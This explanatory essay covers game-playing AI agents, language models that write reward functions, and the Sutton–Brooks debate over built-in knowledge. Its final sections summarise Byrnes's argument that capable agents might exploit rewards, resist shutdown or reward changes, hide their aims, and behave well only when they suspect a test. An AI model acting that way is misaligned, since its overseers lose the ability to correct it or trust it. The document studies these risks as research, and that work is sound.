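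Faldor and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Mineflayer reveals blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, neither of which human players can see. The game was set to Easy, the model already knew a great deal about Minecraft, and they did only one run. They also cite an earlier dragon kill on Normal difficulty by a single Claude Opus 5 agent, which had 37 high-level Minecraft tools. Not every long run goes as well. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but spent hours growing potatoes after an explosion.

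### Games that come without instructions

Players have written about NetHack and Minecraft for years, so an agent's success in those games could come largely from what its model had read. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of what a model can work out for itself. It is a collection of small turn-based games made for this purpose, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out.

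ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned these games into compact logical rules. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which steps to take next. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a harness that let it run code, Astra also wrote small software libraries. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. This resembles the loop in which Gemini revised its harness, except that Astra set up the tests itself.

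The score depended heavily on what Astra could carry from one step to the next:

| Reasoning effort | Only the notes it chose to keep | Its hidden reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The second harness also summarised long conversations automatically, so the hidden reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the notes clearly didn't contain everything that helped Astra play. Someone who reads only such an agent's written rules may therefore miss part of what guides its play.

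Astra also learned quickly. With maximum effort and the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It probably didn't do this by recalling guides to these particular games. But as ARC Prize points out, the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, so they leave out a lot of what makes NetHack difficult.

### When the model writes the reward

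A language model can also write the reward function, which is then used to train a separate network to play. The best-known early example is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Lou and colleagues describe it as an evolutionary search over reward functions. GPT-4 was given a description of the task and the simulator's code, and wrote several rewards as short programs. Reinforcement learning trained a policy on each one. The system measured how well each policy did the actual task, then gave GPT-4 the best reward and a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training. GPT-4 used this feedback to write better versions. On 29 simulated robotics tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts 83% of the time.

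This automates the trial and error that most designers in Booth and colleagues' survey had used to choose their rewards. It catches any mistake that shows up in a test run. If GPT-4 wrote a one-sided bonus for approaching the goal, the agent would go round in circles and do badly at the task, so the search would drop that reward.

The system still needs a person to supply a measure of success. If that measure were the game score in CoastRunners, the model might propose a sensible reward for progress around the course, but the search would tend to discard it in favour of one that taught the boat to circle the lagoon, because circling scores higher. Automation can't fix a faulty objective, and a harder search may exploit the fault sooner. Test runs also wouldn't reveal problems that appear only with a larger network, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks, or on new levels, as in CoinRun.

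One remedy is to limit what the model may write, as Potteiger and colleagues did with their template and logic solver. A simpler limit follows from the 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping. Instead of writing rewards, the model writes a function that scores situations, and fixed code turns the score into a reward:

```
if the game is over:  new_score = 0
else:                 new_score = score(new_state)

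extra_reward = 0.9 * new_score - score(old_state)
```

Suppose a model assigns a score of 1 to holding the key and 2 to opening the door in the two-room maze, and the agent can also drop the key. If the model writes these scores as direct bonuses, the eight-step solution is worth about 2.8, including 1 for the goal. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the key forever is worth about 4.7, so the best policy never opens the door. If the same scores go through the code above, with 3 subtracted from each, the extra rewards add up to 3 for every policy. The solution then beats the loop by 0.48, the same margin as without shaping. The fixed code prevents this problem with loops whatever scores the model writes.

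If the model rewrites its potential function during training, Devlin and Kudenko's condition on changing potentials still applies. A safe score can also guide the agent poorly, whether a person or a model writes it, as the straight-line potential did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task.

### Whose knowledge was it?

These agents don't fit well into the old contrast between rules and learning. The programs for Minesweeper and rock-paper-scissors are ordinary rule-based policies, except that a model wrote them. In Minecraft and NetHack, the model also kept making decisions during play, so the programs were only part of the policy. Reading all of them would not show what the agent would write next.

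| Case | What the model wrote | Writing about the game | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-player text games | The whole policy | Plenty for familiar games such as Minesweeper | Function templates, scoring rule and revision loop |
| NetHack skill library | Only the choice of skill or command | Plenty | 78 skills; map and inventory tracking |
| NetHack, Astra's win | Harness, helper programs and moves | Plenty, plus the source code | The terminal and server |
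| Minecraft | Programs and plans | Plenty | Mineflayer and its path-finding |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Notes, and solvers where it could run code | Probably none | The harnesses |

Few of the experiments changed one ingredient at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The main exception for human-made tools is the study of the NetHack skill library, in which the relative benefit of skills generally grew with model size. Among the Llama models, skills multiplied the depth reached by 1.7 for the smallest and by 3.0 for the largest. All the models in the study were much weaker than Astra, which won by writing its own tools, so the trend may not hold for stronger models.

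The best evidence on whether a model needs human writing about a game comes from ARC-AGI-3, where the model did very well without any. NetHack is a much longer game with far more ways to die, and nobody has tested whether Astra could win it without the source code and everything its model had read. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their Minecraft run, which tests whether a model can turn its knowledge into working programs, not whether it can master a game it has never seen.

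The coding is the strongest evidence that the model itself contributed. Players had written down how to win NetHack long before 2021, but a person still had to turn that knowledge into a bot, and the best bot in the challenge played barely above beginner level. Astra did this coding itself. It could also change its approach in the middle of a game, whereas AutoAscend could use only the strategies its programmers had thought of.

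Readable rules are useful only if someone reads them. A designer could check the Minesweeper program in an afternoon and correct its assumption about ten mines. Checking 2,783 Minecraft programs would take much longer. Faldor and colleagues relied partly on a fifth agent, which watched the run for cheating and false claims, and they also reviewed a sample of the logs themselves.

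## Does the record show that hand-built knowledge always loses?

For decades, people wrote by hand the rules that the best chess programs used to evaluate positions, and training eventually replaced most of them. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that this pattern runs through 70 years of artificial intelligence and that researchers keep failing to learn from it. The essay has become the usual starting point for arguments about how much knowledge a designer should build into a system.

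### Why Sutton expects general methods to win

Sutton's main premise is that the price of computing falls exponentially. Most researchers work as if their computing budget were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve an agent. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing becomes available. Search and learning can use it to look further ahead or play more practice games, whereas a computer a thousand times faster would not improve AutoAscend's rules about eating corpses.

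Go-specific features and training targets made the Go program KataGo train about 2.6 times as fast. If the computing power available at a given price doubled every year, a team without that knowledge could make up the difference by waiting roughly 17 months.

Sutton's examples from games are chess, where deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, and Go, where search and self-play succeeded 20 years later. He finds the same history in speech recognition and computer vision. In his account, built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", then stops helping and can hold back progress. He argues that it takes time away from general methods, that researchers become attached to it, and that it makes programs more complicated and harder to scale up. He concludes that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that let an agent make its own discoveries, and leave out their own ideas about space,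 objects, symmetries and other agents.

AlphaZero supports the point about symmetries, since it beat AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetry of the Go board. Sutton's chess example, Deep Blue, supports his argument less clearly than he suggests, because Deep Blue combined deep search with a large hand-written evaluation. The match therefore didn't test computing against human knowledge. Stockfish fits the argument better, because its hand-written evaluation eventually added almost nothing to what a trained network provided.

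### Brooks counts the human work

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that learning moves the human work somewhere else. Convolutional networks, a celebrated success of deep learning, recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because people designed them to. He thinks a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the rest of the network's structure, plan its training, and collect and label its data. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work.

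He also thinks that some networks fail because they lack built-in knowledge. One network for self-driving cars read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no reliable way to work out an object's real colour from the colours in a camera image.

Brooks's other objections are about the resources that learning requires. People can learn from a handful of examples where a network may need billions, and only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs. A self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks also doubted Sutton's premise, because some chip designers thought the doubling time for computing on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. At that rate, it would take nearly 28 years of chip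 improvement to match the gain from KataGo's Go knowledge. Laboratories can use more chips instead of waiting for better ones, as DeepMind did for AlphaZero, but that costs more. Brooks's own lesson is that researchers should consider all the resources a solution uses, and that every solution so far has needed a lot of human ingenuity.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as human knowledge. In his essay, Sutton accepts that modern vision networks build in convolution and certain invariances. He objects to building in what people know about a particular subject. Convolution is useful for both photographs and Go boards, whereas a rule against punching floating eyes is useful only in NetHack. Brooks counts both as human knowledge, and he is clearly right that all of the famous learned agents relied on human design. But if every kind of design counts against Sutton, no result could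 support him, because somebody has to write the learning algorithm.

A more informative question is whether the work specific to each game is shrinking. AlphaZero needed less of it than AlphaGo. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness for NetHack, and Faldor and colleagues gave their Minecraft team no game-specific tools beyond a standard library. Dreamer 4, however, returned to human recordings.

One commenter on Brooks's essay suggests encoding knowledge so that it rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones, and adds that how to do this isn't at all obvious. Potential-based shaping does something similar for rewards by guiding the learner without changing which policy is best.

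### Small budgets and large ones

Sutton is mainly making a claim about the long run, while Brooks is asking what a solution costs now. It is therefore possible for hand-built knowledge to win on a fixed budget and lose as budgets grow. The main cases fit that description fairly well, with some exceptions:

| Game | With a small budget | With more computing or a better learner |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Hand-made features took a self-play network from intermediate to expert level | No clean test without the features |
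| Go | Go-specific knowledge sped up KataGo's training | AlphaZero became superhuman without it |
| Chess | Hand-written evaluation led for decades | Trained networks replaced it, but Stockfish kept hand-written search rules |
| Tetris | A hand-tuned formula beat early learners a hundredfold | Automatic tuning won, using hand-made features |
| microRTS | Scripts won until 2023 | A learned agent won the competition but failed on the largest map |
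| StarCraft II | AlphaStar was very weak without human games | Unknown beyond 10 billion steps |
| NetHack | Rules won in 2021 | A language model won in 2026, with the source code to consult |

Hand-built knowledge doesn't always help, even in the short term. OpenAI Five's penalties for leaving an assigned area made little difference, and labels for AutoAscend's strategies lowered the score of the larger network that learned to imitate it. Scripts don't always win on a small budget either. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that a self-play agent trained on a single desktop computer won 90% of its games against the strategy game's hardest built-in opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double income. That opponent is probably easier to beat than a bot written for a competition. The agent also had help, because it received numbers describing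 the game instead of the picture on the screen, and its training kept adjusting the opponent's income to hold the win rate near 50%.

At the other extreme, an unlimited budget would make Sutton's claim trivially true, because random play would eventually win any winnable game. The important question is how far learning gets on a budget that somebody might pay for.

### Twenty billion steps of Craftax

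A September 2026 run in Craftax is good new evidence on this question. Craftax combines NetHack's dungeon with Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game. The player gathers materials, makes tools and armour, learns spells and fights down through the dungeon to a final boss on level 8. *CODE-SHARP*, published in February 2026, reported that no trained algorithm was known to have got beyond the first four levels.

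*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent that reached level 6 without human recordings or hand-written rules. It learned from scratch with PPO, the standard algorithm used in the MiniGrid lava experiments, and a 14-million-parameter network with memory. After 20 billion steps, its return was 162, or 71% of the maximum.

Craftax is hard partly because a game can last 100,000 steps, so the agent has to work out which actions led to a reward much later. Making armour, for example, takes time and exposes the player to monsters, and it helps only later in the dungeon. Most rewards are also hard to find. The game has 67 achievements, and each gives a reward the first time the player unlocks it in an episode. Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. It entered the dungeon in 0.4% of them and never unlocked 53 of the achievements.

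Cornelisse concludes that those 53 require some learning, but 1,000 episodes may have been too few for random play to unlock the easier ones. Twenty billion steps are enough for at least 2 million episodes, so random play would unlock an achievement with a 1 in 100,000 chance per episode about 20 times. Luck alone surely wouldn't unlock the deeper achievements. The agent gets to them because each achievement it masters makes others easier to reach.

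The intermediate rewards that Craftax's designers chose therefore make a distant goal much easier to reach. Suppose a goal takes ten discoveries, and an agent has a 1% chance per attempt of making each one by accident once it has mastered those before it. With a reward for every discovery, it needs about 100 attempts for each, or 1,000 in all, plus the practice needed to master them. With a reward only for the last, it has to make all ten by luck in the same episode, which happens about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

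The result still counts in Sutton's favour, because a standard algorithm did much better than earlier trained agents. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra training. Cornelisse's run was 20 times as long as the 1 billion steps often used in Craftax experiments, including those in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), but other settings may also have differed.

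More training doesn't solve every task, even in a simpler game. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained a PPO agent for 100 billion steps on Craftax-Classic, a fast rewrite of Crafter. The gains began to shrink at around 10 billion steps, when the agent collected a diamond in 35% of episodes. After all 100 billion steps, it still struggled to collect diamonds and to grow a plant to eat.

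The same game shows that careful design can reduce how much experience an agent needs. The agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* earned 69.7% of the maximum reward after 1 million steps, against 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for people. This result came from design choices such as a policy network that combines convolution with a memory. These choices could fairly count as either the general methods Sutton favors or the human ingenuity Brooks emphasizes.

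Plain PPO reaches about 90% in Craftax-Classic, but it needs 1 billion steps. That takes less than an hour on one GPU, because Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run up to 250 times as fast. There is little reason to save steps when they run that quickly. A robot that acts 20 times a second would need 14 hours for 1 million steps and nearly 32 years for 20 billion, so careful design could be far more valuable than computing power outside a simulator.

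### Is a reward enough?

Neither 2019 essay says much about whether an agent will do what its designer wants. Sutton came closer to that question in *Reward is Enough* (2021), written with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. They proposed that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. A squirrel trying only to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and stop other squirrels from stealing them. The proposal is about abilities, and an agent could develop all of them while pursuing something its designer never wanted.

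In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect agents to gain superhuman abilities mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on things the world already measures, such as exam results, profit or energy use. They acknowledge that a single fixed measure wouldn't let users direct an agent as they liked, so they propose a neural network that chooses and combines measures to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then says how satisfied they are, and the system uses that feedback to adjust the network.

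In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful future AI will be built around reinforcement learning but expects this plan to fail. An agent could raise the fitness reward by forcing the user to exercise without end, or by attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker. User feedback might catch the paint shaker, but user satisfaction is also a measurement, and a capable agent may find ways to raise it that the user wouldn't want.

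According to Byrnes, reinforcement learning has produced impressive results despite such problems because developers rely on trial and error, like the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey, and change the reward or the training environment when an agent misbehaves. Byrnes thinks this works well now and will keep working for a while, but would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat a shutdown or a change to its reward as another obstacle. Such an agent might hide what it was trying to do until its developers could no longer stop it.

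A correct reward might not prevent this either. An agent that plans ahead generally judges its plans by its learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because they have learned to value not being addicted, even though taking it would feel rewarding. The reward can correct the agent's estimates only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to prevent corrections.

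Byrnes thinks today's language models mostly avoid specification failures because they take much of their behaviour from human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up, Byrnes expects these failures to return in the next kind of AI, because programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language.

The record from games supports part of this argument. The CoastRunners boat exploited its reward, and in Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks, larger networks exploited theirs more than smaller ones did. In CoinRun, the agent's value estimate was highest next to the wall, although the reward was for the coin. But none of those agents could have planned ways to get around its programmers, so these cases can't test the prediction about resisting correction, which rests on reasoning about much more capable agents.

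Gran Turismo Sophy is a more encouraging case. Its designers adjusted the collision penalties to fit the judgement of stewards and test drivers. That is close to what Silver and Sutton propose, with people doing the job of the reward network. More computing couldn't have replaced that judgement, because how much contact between cars is acceptable depends on what people think is fair. In chess, it could replace a hand-written estimate of what an isolated pawn is worth, because the rules determine who wins.

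### Games are an unusual sample

After three years of work on simulated driving, Cornelisse wrote in *Training artificial electric fish in under a minute* (2026) that reinforcement learning needs a clear objective, a sufficiently accurate model of what each action does, and a lot of samples. Most of the games in this record meet all three needs. It is usually clear who won, the rules are exact, and a computer can play the games thousands of times faster than people can.

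Like games, driving has explicit rules, but it also depends on conventions, such as whether to slow down and let a pedestrian cross. Cornelisse points out that in biology it can be unclear which mechanisms to simulate, and experiments are slow. A record made up mostly of games is therefore likely to overstate how easily learning would win elsewhere. The record is also biased because researchers often pick games for being isolated and easy to measure, and because laboratories have more reason to publicise victories than failed attempts.

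The bias doesn't always favour learning, though. Exact rules also help programmers, as NetHack's source code helped the AutoAscend team. In a field where nobody knows the rules, hand-written programs may do badly too.

Sutton's examples from outside games partly answer the charge that he selected favourable cases. Learned systems beat hand-built ones in speech recognition and image labelling, where there is no exact simulator or final score. They learned from large sets of recordings and pictures, though Brooks would point out that people had to collect and label them.

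### Results that would count against each side

Sutton's claim would be much weaker if a hand-built program stayed ahead in some game while the compute used to train its learned rivals grew a hundredfold or more. Finding diamonds in Craftax-Classic might be such a case, if somebody wrote a bot that did it reliably and general learners still couldn't. A cleaner test would be to train KataGo with and without its Go-specific parts until neither version improved. If the version with them were still clearly stronger, the knowledge would have raised its final strength as well as shortening its training.

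Evidence against Brooks would have to show that a general agent costs less than one designed for the task, with salaries, data, chips and electricity all counted. Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that each new game can require very little design work. The cost of training Astra counts too, but it could be modest when spread over thousands of tasks.

Silver and Sutton's proposal could fail the way Pan and colleagues' proxies did. To test this, researchers could train increasingly capable agents on a reward that users adjust, then check whether the users are better off. If reported satisfaction kept rising while the users' fitness or Spanish got worse, the feedback would not be correcting the reward.

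Byrnes's prediction is harder to test. If very capable agents of this kind repeatedly passed up chances to exploit their rewards or avoid correction, that would count against it. But an agent that is good at planning might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, so good behaviour would be weak evidence unless researchers could also inspect the plans it had considered and rejected.
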